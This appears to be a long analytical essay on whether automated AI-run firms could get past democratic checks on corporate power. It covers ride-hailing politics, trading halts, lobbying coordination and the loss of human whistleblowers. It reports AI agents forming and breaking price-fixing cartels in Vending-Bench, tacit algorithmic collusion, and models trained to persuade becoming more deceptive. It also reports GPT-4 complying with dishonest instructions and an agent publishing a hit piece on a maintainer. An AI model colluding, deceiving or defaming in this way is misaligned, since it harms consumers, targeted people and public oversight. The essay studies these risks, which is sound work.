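Ride-hailing firms show how a company can become established before lawmakers decide whether to allow it. Most large American cities limit the number of taxis. In the 75 years before Barry and Pollman wrote, the number of taxi licences in New York grew from about 12,000 to about 13,000. Uber added almost 12,000 cars to the city's streets in four years. The company often started operating in a city without settling whether its service was legal, and at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Once enough voters relied on the service, banning it became politically difficult. Barry and Pollman call this strategy growing "too big to ban".

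Uber then mobilised its customers. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them emailed him. It also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth in New York, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for a car under his plan. Users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

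The public may not have lost power in these disputes. The customers were real people who liked the service, and the rules they helped defeat had protected taxi owners from competition for decades. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that companies that break the law this way can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. But Uber chose which question to put to its customers. It often wanted less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators did, and passengers who signed a petition to keep the service running did not necessarily want either.

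Barry and Pollman think the strategy works best for a business that can add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to a wide range of people. Most firms in the production web would have few customers to mobilise, because they would sell steel, machinery or electricity to one another. The DAOs in version 1d of Critch's story are much better placed to win public support because they give houses away. At their peak rate of 100,000 a day, they would finish six million homes during a 60-day comment period and 146 million during a four-year rulemaking, roughly as many as the United States has now. By then, deciding whether to allow the programme would mean deciding whether to evict people.

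### Whether the law sets the pace

An objector can reply that however fast a company works to influence elections and laws, it can't get results before the elections are held and the laws are passed. A company that finishes its campaign in a minute still has to wait until November for the vote. Its opponents have the same months to prepare, so most of its speed is wasted.

This is a good answer when the company needs a decision before it can act. Many US states banned carmakers from selling directly to customers, so Tesla had to win over one legislature after another, and it lost sales with every delay. But when a company can act until someone stops it, delay helps it. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made this point about the home rental company Airbnb. He expected that debating, passing and enforcing new rules would take longer than Airbnb needed to become a viable global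 business, and that most people would probably be on its side by then.

Much therefore depends on whether the law requires permission in advance. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, however fast it can make the pills. The automated firms in Critch's story, which outpace their regulators, mostly seem to need no such permission. AI products today often don't need it either. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that AI rules often arrive only after design choices have had wide effects that are hard to undo.

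### Trading halts

Financial markets have already had to deal with machines that act faster than their supervisors, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in E-Minis, contracts that track a US share index, for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover.

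No supervisor could have understood the problem in five seconds. Regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The pause worked because people had decided beforehand when trading should stop, and a machine carried out the decision. In June, before the full findings came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the idea to individual shares. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

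People can therefore restore a check that speed has removed without becoming as fast as the machines. But a trading halt works because all the trades pass through exchanges that can refuse them, and because everyone can see the price that triggers the halt. Most corporate influence has no equivalent of either. No one can suspend a public debate for five minutes because opinion has moved by 10%, and few people would want a government to have that power.

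Stopping a company from creating facts on the ground is easier. A court can order it to stop expanding until a case is decided. New York's attorney general asked for such an order in 2014, when Lyft, Uber's main rival, planned to launch there despite warnings from three agencies. A legislature could also provide for a halt in advance, for example by requiring a review before any housing programme exceeds 10,000 homes. Such a rule has to exist before the building starts, and a government may hesitate to pass it if other countries are competing for the same firms.

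### Regulators that use AI

Regulators could also use AI to move faster. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that Gemini should produce a draft rule within 20 minutes, and that the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was not yet public.

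However quickly an agency drafts a rule, it still has to take public comments, justify the final rule in detail and defend it in court, as Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. White House review typically takes another 60 days and sometimes 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Suppose an agency spends one month on the draft, two on White House review, two on public comment and two on a second review of the final version. The rule would take seven months even if the agency could answer every comment instantly. That is much faster than four years, but a company that revised its campaign weekly could still revise it about 30 times before the rule was finished.

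Court challenges may also cancel out some of the time agencies save by writing rules with AI. Former federal officials warn that judges could overturn such rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If a judge threw out a rule against an automated firm, the firm could keep growing while the agency started again. But rules written with AI may be difficult to challenge. The law professor Bridget Dooling notes, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not disclose which rules they wrote with AI, and that people often cannot tell from the text.

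A faster regulator does not necessarily give the public more control. Zerzan told colleagues that the department needed only a "good enough" rule, not even a very good one, and that it was "flooding the zone". Ascher mentions that some in the administration had earlier hoped AI could help repeal half of all federal regulations within months. A residents' group with one volunteer lawyer might answer one proposal a month but not twenty, whereas a large company could answer them all. Speeding up the state in this way would leave the public, as well as companies, less time to react.

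### The tests applied to speed

Faster messages and adjustment fail all three earlier tests. They leave opponents less time to answer each claim, but no less time before the decision the company wants to influence. Courts and voters can still act against the company, and a later government can repeal a rule the company won.

Creating facts on the ground faster can get a firm past existing checks if it needs no permission in advance and can finish before anyone is able to stop it. Ride-hailing firms came close, but New York had several years to act and capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018. A firm that could house millions of people during one comment period would leave a city no such time. A court could still order the firm to stop building, but reversal would be much harder because the people living in six million new homes would need somewhere else to go. A city that wants fewer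 ride-hailing cars can refuse to license more and wait for the old ones to wear out.

The objector can fairly say that companies run by people invented this strategy. Those companies carried it out only as fast as they could raise money, recruit drivers and sign up customers, which has usually given a determined government time to respond. An automated firm would remove that check only if it could build and distribute things far faster, which depends more on its factories and robots than on its public relations.

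## What closer coordination would add

Companies often want opposite things from a government. A steelmaker may lobby for a tariff on imported steel while a carmaker, which buys steel, lobbies against it. Officials hear both sides, and each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. These conflicts limit what any one company can get.

Companies that agree can still fail to act together. Mancur Olson's explanation of why households don't organise against a tariff also applies to companies. Suppose ten companies would each gain $10 million from the repeal of a safety rule, and a campaign costing $30 million is certain to get it repealed. Together they would gain $100 million, but the campaign costs more than any one company would gain. Each would prefer the other nine to pay, and if they all wait, the rule stays.

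Automated firms might get around both obstacles by striking deals more easily than companies run by people. How much this would add depends on how well companies already coordinate.

### How companies coordinate now

Companies usually address Olson's problem through trade associations. Members' dues pay for lobbyists, and members keep paying partly because the association offers things that outsiders don't get, such as market data or training. A big company may also fund a campaign alone. If one of the ten companies stood to gain $40 million from the repeal, it would have reason to pay the whole $30 million, and the other nine would benefit for free. Olson's problem is therefore worst in industries with many small companies.

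Rivalry is also weaker than the steel example suggests. Gilens and Page found that business groups rarely oppose each other on an issue, and internet providers jointly funded the 2017 campaign against net neutrality.

American law treats joint lobbying much more leniently than other cooperation between competitors. People who fix prices can go to prison under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but competitors who agree on what to tell Congress usually face no liability under it. This protection comes from a dispute between railroads and truckers. Twenty-four eastern railroads ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, according to *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc. (1961)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. They used the "third-party technique", in which apparently independent people deliver a message that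 a company has paid for. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that punishing the railroads for this campaign under the Sherman Act violated their right to petition the government.

In 1965 the Court extended the protection to joint efforts meant to eliminate competition, according to the trade magazine Railway Age. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the two cases.

The doctrine does not protect a "sham", a petition that a company files only to interfere with a competitor's business. But Patel (2024) points out that the Supreme Court's two decisions on shams set different standards and federal appeals courts disagree about how to apply them. According to MTSU, the Court has also never settled whether the doctrine is part of the First Amendment or only a reading of antitrust law. This matters because Congress could change the doctrine by statute only if it rests on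 antitrust law alone.

*Antitrust and Corruption*, an article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the Court or Congress should overrule the 1961 decision and protect only what the Constitution requires. The First Amendment has never protected false statements to government agencies, for example. But a narrower doctrine could hurt ordinary people. Developers sometimes sue residents who defeat a building project at the local council, and the residents can use Noerr-Pennington in their defence.

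In *American Business and Political Power*, Mark Smith analysed American lawmaking since the Second World War and found that business, even when united, loses legislative battles unless the public supports it. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most press attention, so voters learn where their representatives stand and can punish them at the next election. Smith thinks corporations gain the most influence over legislation when they work with organisations such as think tanks to change what Americans believe the government should do.

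Smith's finding might not hold for automated firms. Organising a joint campaign takes time and money, so companies may save it for major issues, which the press also covers. If automation made joint campaigns quicker and cheaper, companies could also unite over obscure rules that no newspaper follows. Business probably already gets its way most often on such rules.

### Whether AI systems would cooperate better

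Critch and Christiano argued about cooperation in the comments under Critch's post. Critch imagined two competing cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares only about efficient production. This makes that culture more productive, so the other has to allow a similar subculture to keep up. Critch expects the parts of each culture that handle production to cooperate very well with each other and eventually overwhelm the people they were supposed to serve.

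Christiano asked why companies in the production web would cooperate so well. If the United States and China each have a widget industry, Critch's argument seems to require the two industries to coordinate better than the two countries do. But an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate companies that gave them away. A monopoly in the production web would not sell to other firms at cost either, because it could earn more by charging a high price.

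Critch replied that automated firms are better negotiators, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less whenever both would gain. For example, if a steel monopoly supplies a robot monopoly and each adds a large markup, robots become so expensive that both lose sales. They could earn more by lowering their markups together.

He also expects the parts of each company that are best at bargaining to grow until they run the whole company. These parts tend to have simple goals, because simple goals are easier to bargain over. Two firms can easily agree to produce more, but would struggle to agree on how to safeguard human values.

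Christiano is more convincing on cooperation in general. Two companies that both lower their markups are acting out of ordinary self-interest, and countries can also make deals that benefit both sides, using the same negotiating software. Another commenter pointed out that a handful of governments have legal authority over most of the world's big companies, few enough to bargain with each other.

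Critch's point about simple goals is stronger when applied to lobbying. Ten companies that want a rule repealed only have to agree on who pays, while ten countries that want to jointly regulate those companies have to agree on what the rule says, how to check that everyone enforces it, and what to do about a country that doesn't. The countries in version 1c fail to agree and undercut each other. But companies run by people already have this advantage over governments, so Critch's point supports the objection.

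Critch does not think cooperation is bad in itself. In his view, company boards keep loosening their control over their AI managers because each fears falling behind, even though they would all prefer everyone to slow down. He suggests that antitrust law is one reason they don't agree to slow down together. Closer coordination between companies could therefore help the public in some cases, even if it also made their lobbying more effective.

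### Deals between AI agents

In simulated businesses, AI agents readily make deals with their competitors and often break them. Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In its Arena mode, several models run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

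Later Anthropic models did the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and once planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer in order to dictate that competitor's prices.

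Many of these agreements were fragile. In a simulated vending contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed similar arrangements. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

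A lobbying coalition could be more stable than a vending cartel because it is legal, so courts can enforce its contracts. The ten companies that want the safety rule repealed could sign a contract under which each pays $3 million only if all ten sign. Each company has good reason to sign, because refusing would save it $3 million but lose it the $10 million it would have gained from the repeal.

Companies run by people can already do this, but they have to negotiate the terms, and any of the ten can hold out for a smaller share of the cost. Lawyers for ten companies can probably reach an agreement fairly quickly. With ten thousand companies, the negotiation might cost more than the campaign, so automated bargaining could make a real difference.

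In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software enforces the DAOs' contracts, so the DAOs may not even need a court. Several of them subsidise housing that improves the image of them all, although Critch does not explain why none of them leaves the others to pay. But even in this story, the DAOs are still rivals. Near the end of version 1d, three DAOs that are covering the planet with factories divide it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. Each then fortifies its own sector in case of a later war with the other two.

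### Coordination without a deal

Firms can also keep prices high without agreeing to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices over many rounds for two simulated firms with competing products. After each round, each model saw both prices and its own firm's sales. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a machine. The models could communicate only through their prices.

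The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked at the reasoning the models wrote before setting a price. Models that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues then rewound some of the simulations, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let them continue. The model set a substantially higher price than it had without the passage, so this reasoning seems to be part of the cause of the high prices. The models also tended to answer a competitor's low price with several rounds of low prices of their own,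 which makes undercutting less profitable. The main results held for a newer model, GPT-5.2, and for firms that used different pricing algorithms.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms could not communicate directly, but they still divided the markets between them, each specialising in certain products. Antitrust law mainly prohibits agreements, so a prosecutor may have no case against firms that never made one, even though customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

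Copies of a single model might also coordinate on lobbying. Suppose the ten companies all ask the same model whether to pay for the campaign against the safety rule. If it gives them all the same answer, either all ten pay or none does. A model that took this into account would advise them all to pay, without any negotiation between them. But a company could tell its copy to look for ways to let the others pay, and the pricing experiments suggest that small differences in instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably.

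In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai points out that the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people, which eventually stops companies from growing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A team of 10 people has 45 pairs who might disagree, and a team of 100 has 4,950. If AI systems that all shared the chief executive's goals did all the work, most of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not control the whole economy.

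Critch thinks something like this happens in the production web, where groups with the same values coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Christiano replied that Dai's examples do not fit the production web, because it consists of separate firms that compete for profit, and a firm that shared its infrastructure with all the others would lose out to one that charged for it.

### What competition selects

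Competition can also make firms behave alike by rewarding the same behaviour in all of them. If one firm wins customers with a new sales method, others copy it or lose business. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such competition rewards deception. Two small language models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair.

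El and Zou then trained Llama and Qwen on the winning messages. The table shows the results for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. "False content" means misrepresentation of the product in sales pitches, and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
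|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In most cases the models became both more persuasive and less truthful, despite instructions to stay truthful. But Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without winning many more contests. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou did not repeat this test with campaign statements, so the effect on real voters is unknown.

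Competition could therefore make a whole industry more deceptive without any agreement, but it does not solve Olson's problem. A firm that deceives its customers keeps the extra profit. But when a firm pays to repeal a rule, all its competitors benefit, and it ends up poorer than those that paid nothing. Competition would therefore tend to weed out firms that pay for a common cause, unless a contract forces everyone to contribute.

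### From prices to politics

The pricing experiments are only a rough guide to lobbying. Firms that keep prices high can see each other's prices and punish a cheat by cutting their own. A firm that stops helping with a lobbying campaign is harder to notice, and harder to punish because the others cannot bring back the safety rule for that firm alone. The experiments also involved only two or three firms, whereas a production web would contain many more. Lobbying is easier in other ways, because it is legal and a firm does not have to turn away customers to take part.

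Firms also have real conflicts of interest over policy, but skilled negotiators could settle some of these privately. Suppose the steel tariff would gain the steelmaker $50 million and cost the carmaker $30 million. The steelmaker could pay the carmaker $40 million to stop opposing it, and each would end up $10 million better off than with no tariff. Officials would then hear only the case for the tariff. Car buyers would pay more but have no part in the deal.

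Companies run by people can make such a deal too, but they have to notice the opportunity, agree on a price and trust each other to keep quiet. Software that did all of this easily could make private settlements much more common, and the public would lose an ally with each one.

### Whether rivalry would disappear

Better bargaining would weaken rivalry without removing it. Firms could settle more disputes in private, but the vending experiments suggest that AI agents break their promises when cheating is profitable. Some disputes have no settlement that suits both sides. If the tariff would cost the carmaker more than it is worth to the steelmaker, the steelmaker would lose money by paying the carmaker enough not to oppose it.

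Rivalry would disappear only if a single owner or AI system controlled most firms, as Dai imagines. This would be a difference in kind, because officials would hear one view from business on every subject. Regulators can block mergers that would create such a company, but antitrust law does little to restrain the firms in version 1a because their goods are so cheap.

Closer coordination between separate firms would leave most existing remedies in place. Antitrust law may not reach firms that raise prices without an agreement, but it already permits joint lobbying, so automated firms would gain no new freedom to lobby together. Voters could still turn against a united industry, as they have in the cases Smith studied. A later legislature could repeal a law that a coalition had won, although the coalition could campaign against the repeal if it still existed.

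## What the absence of human staff would add

A company with human staff can only do what enough of them agree to do. This limit weakens or disappears in an automated firm, which by definition has few or no staff. Greater scale, speed and coordination, by contrast, depend on how good the technology becomes.

Commenters discussed this difference under the post in which Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on gradual disempowerment. One agreed with the paper but thought it neglected a broader trend of corporations and bureaucracies taking power from people, which began long ago and which AI would continue. Another replied that AI is different because organisations would no longer need to keep some humans happy and healthy enough to run them, a need that gives those humans some bargaining power. The critic thought this answer left out other limits on corporations. They can do only what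 they can convince people to do, and their directors have at least somewhat human aims. Employees can report a crime, and they have to worry about the law if they help to commit one.

The critic then argued that losing these limits would be ordinary loss of control. On this view, the process is the same as today's until the last humans stop taking part in decisions, and that step does harm only if the AI systems' aims conflict with ours, which is the traditional worry about AI. A member of Kulveit's team answered that the paper already treats organisations as limited to what human minds can think of and human staff are willing to carry out.

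The critic is right that much of the process is old, but the last step doesn't require anyone to lose control of an AI system. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tells its AI staff to hide a spill from the regulator, and they do. The owner has full control, but the public has lost the shift worker who might have phoned the regulator. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments may like AI officials because such systems, if successfully controlled, do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A company board could like them for the same reason.

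### What employees can do to their employer

Staff limit a company in several ways, some during a campaign and some long afterwards:

- They can refuse an instruction, or carry it out so slowly that it fails.
- They can quit, which costs the company their skills and may make outsiders curious.
- They can leak documents to a reporter, a regulator or a rival.
- They can testify in court or before a legislature about what their managers knew.
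- They can vote against their employer's interests, and campaign against them.
- They can go to prison or pay damages, so they have a personal reason to avoid breaking the law.

Political action is the least obvious of these. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the speed of AI development. Critics cannot easily dismiss the signatories as ignorant of the industry, and their employers cannot easily replace them all. An automated firm could quickly produce as many letters, but none would come from a person who has inside knowledge and risks a job by speaking out.

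Government staff provide a similar check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply a law, and that police and soldiers can question or refuse orders. If a company wins over the head of an agency, the agency's inspectors may still do their jobs properly or tell a newspaper what has happened. They could do neither if the agency had automated their work too.

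### How the tobacco industry's secrets came out

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as an example of economic power changing both state policy and public attitudes. The campaign is a good test of how much staff matter because so much of its record is now public.

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They planned to present the link as unproven and call for more research. In January 1954 the companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, promising to put their customers' health first and to fund a research committee. They did fund research, but they also used the committee to keep the public unsure about the link.

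Scientists outside the industry did most of the research showing that smoking kills. The US surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health, could rely on published studies rather than leaks when he concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. But the companies kept most of what they knew secret. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the largest cigarette manufacturers, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

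Insiders contradicted them within weeks. Victor DeNoble told Congress that rats in his laboratory at Philip Morris, which the company closed in 1984, had pressed a lever to get nicotine. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached newspapers and a university researcher that spring. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research whom Brown & Williamson had fired, helped federal regulators and later gave evidence in court and on television.

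State governments began suing the tobacco industry in 1994, and courts made the companies hand over millions of pages of documents. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising, and close the industry's research council and lobbying institute. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades.

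Insiders mattered more to some of these steps than to others, and so would their absence:

| Step | What it needed from insiders | With automated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Studies show that smoking causes cancer | Nothing | Much the same |
| The public learns what the companies knew (1994) | Leaks and testimony | Nobody inside to leak or testify |
| Courts obtain company documents | Written records | Depends on what the systems record and keep |
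| The states reach a settlement (1998) | Evidence from leaks and documents | Probably later or on worse terms |
| A judge finds deliberate deception (2006) | Proof of what executives and scientists knew | Harder to show who intended what |

An automated tobacco company would therefore still face the evidence that its product kills people, but it could claim much more plausibly that it had honestly misread that evidence.

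This reconstruction may overstate how much the leaks mattered. Lawsuits by individual smokers had already forced the release of some internal papers in the 1980s, and the states' lawyers might have obtained the rest without Williams. But someone has to suspect that documents exist before asking a court for them, and people can learn from a leak what to ask for.

### Forty years of silence

The same history also supports the objector. In the four decades between the meeting in New York and the leaks, chemists, lawyers, advertising staff and secretaries worked on the campaign, and nearly all of them kept quiet. DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not testify until ten years after he lost his laboratory. If human staff let a campaign like this run for 40 years, an automated firm may gain little by doing without them.

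Employees can still act as a check, however, even if nearly all of them comply. Suppose 100 employees know a secret, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year. Over a 40-year career, each would have only about a 4% chance of revealing it, but the chance that at least one of them would is 98%. If the company automated their jobs and only three people knew, that chance would fall to 11%.

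These numbers are invented, and real employees do not decide independently. Someone who sees a colleague lose a job for speaking out will be less likely to try it, while a successful leak may encourage others. The example does show why the few employees who speak out matter more than the rest, and why a company can weaken the check long before the last employee leaves. The check is also slow, since the average wait for a first leak would be ten years, during which a tobacco company could keep selling cigarettes.

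Companies can also use public relations to punish staff who speak out. After Wigand came forward, people working for Brown & Williamson compiled a dossier of about 500 pages attacking his character. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* checked it and found little support for many of the claims.

### Who obeys a dishonest instruction

Experiments can compare how often people and AI systems refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which someone sees a series of die rolls and reports the numbers. Each reported number earns that many cents, so the person can earn more by lying.

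The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report for them. Some told the agent to report honestly, and others told it to cheat as much as possible. Another 975 people then acted as agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction writers intended. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second task, agents reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and 26% of people and 61% of GPT-4's responses complied with fully dishonest requests.

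Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by people's moral discomfort with cheating, which a bonus may not be enough to outweigh. The models had no such discomfort to keep them from following a dishonest instruction.

At a 42% compliance rate, a company would have to approach about 12 people on average to fill five posts in a dishonest campaign. The seven or so who refused would know about the plan, so refusal may limit a company more by creating witnesses than by leaving posts empty. A firm using GPT-4 would need only five or six attempts, and it could delete every conversation in which the model refused.

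The 42% figure could overstate how often staff would resist a company in a real job. The human agents in these experiments were strangers who stood to lose a small bonus, whereas a tobacco chemist who refused could lose a salary, a pension and the respect of colleagues. People who object strongly to cigarettes also rarely apply to work for a cigarette company.

The experiments also tested the people giving the orders. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest, but only about 15% chose complete honesty when they could delegate to a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them choose profit without telling the machine to lie.

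Directors of an automated firm who would never order anyone to mislead the public might well tell the software to protect the company's market share. A human manager given the same vague order would have to decide what it permitted, and might go back and ask. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development cites a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm, probably without any instruction to do so, encouraged drivers to relocate, creating an artificial shortage that raised fares.

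### Lobbyists and directors in the law

Much of the law on corporate influence assumes that humans do the influencing. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register and report what they work on. The Act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. It excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying, and this test makes little sense for software.

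The act lists individuals separately from corporations, and in 2012 the Supreme Court read "individual" in a different statute to mean a human being. On a plain reading, an AI system that emails all 535 members of Congress is therefore not a lobbyist, and a firm with no human lobbyists might have nobody to register. A court could instead treat whoever supervises the system as the lobbyist, but a fully automated firm might have no human supervisor.

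Congress could close this gap quite easily. The act already counts electronic messages sent on a client's behalf as lobbying contacts, so a new rule could require registration for these contacts no matter who or what makes them. The gap also makes less difference than it might seem, because the act does not cover campaigns that ask the public to write to Congress. Companies run by people already use these campaigns without disclosing them under the act.

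Automated firms would be harder to hold liable when the case depends on intent. American courts usually convict a company of a crime by attributing to it what an employee or other agent did and intended on the job. Fraud cases depend heavily on intent, and the 2006 tobacco judgment relied on evidence of what particular people had known. A court could still make an automated firm pay for a dangerous product without asking what anyone intended, but it would have more trouble finding that the firm had lied.

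Company law still requires a few humans. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that directors must be natural persons in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. But they propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace it to the company and its human owners.

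Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They doubt this is enough, because an AI system may do something harmful without asking or telling any human. The A-corp would therefore also pay for its own wrongdoing. Its AI managers need money and computing power whatever their goals, so the threat of losing both should make them careful.

This could deter an automated firm from breaking the law in ways that someone is likely to discover. It would do much less to deter misconduct that outsiders can't see, which is where whistleblowers are most useful. Arbel and colleagues also expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, to test new systems for this and to monitor them afterwards. Companies that do this badly would eventually go bankrupt. Such screening would make A-corps more predictable and easier for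 the law to deter, but it would also exclude any system inclined to report its own company, more thoroughly than human employers have ever been able to screen their staff.

### An attack that nobody admits ordering

An incident in February 2026 shows what publicity can look like without a human publicist. According to the software developer Willison (2026), an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the submission because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

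In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers whether someone told the agent to attack him or it did so without being told. He thinks it matters little which is true. He believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites, but this agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets its user write the agent's personality and lets the agent rewrite it. According to Slashdot, he puts the chance that a human posed as the agent at 5%.

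The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. The agent had its own accounts, and the operator switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

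As far as anyone knows, no company was involved in the attack on Shambaugh, and one angry blog post is much less than a lobbying campaign. An objector could also cite the dossier on Wigand, which people compiled for a company that had much more to gain. But that dossier needed investigators and publicists, any of whom could have refused or talked, and reporters found out who was behind it. If the operator of MJ Rathbun is telling the truth, nobody read the attack on Shambaugh before it went online. A person who had to write or approve it might have decided not to publish it.

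The post also seems to have persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is his impression, not a survey. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article after he complained, so correcting the record still took a person who knew what had happened and was willing to say so.

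### AI staff that refuse

Developers can try to build AI systems that refuse dishonest work. Köbis and colleagues tested whether a warning was enough to make models refuse. They gave four models the instructions that called for complete cheating. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. They then added one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each message either in the developer's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request.

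*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with every combination of wording and placement. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless a flat prohibition of the specific lie came at the end of the user's request. So a user who wanted the lie could delete the safeguard that worked on all four models.

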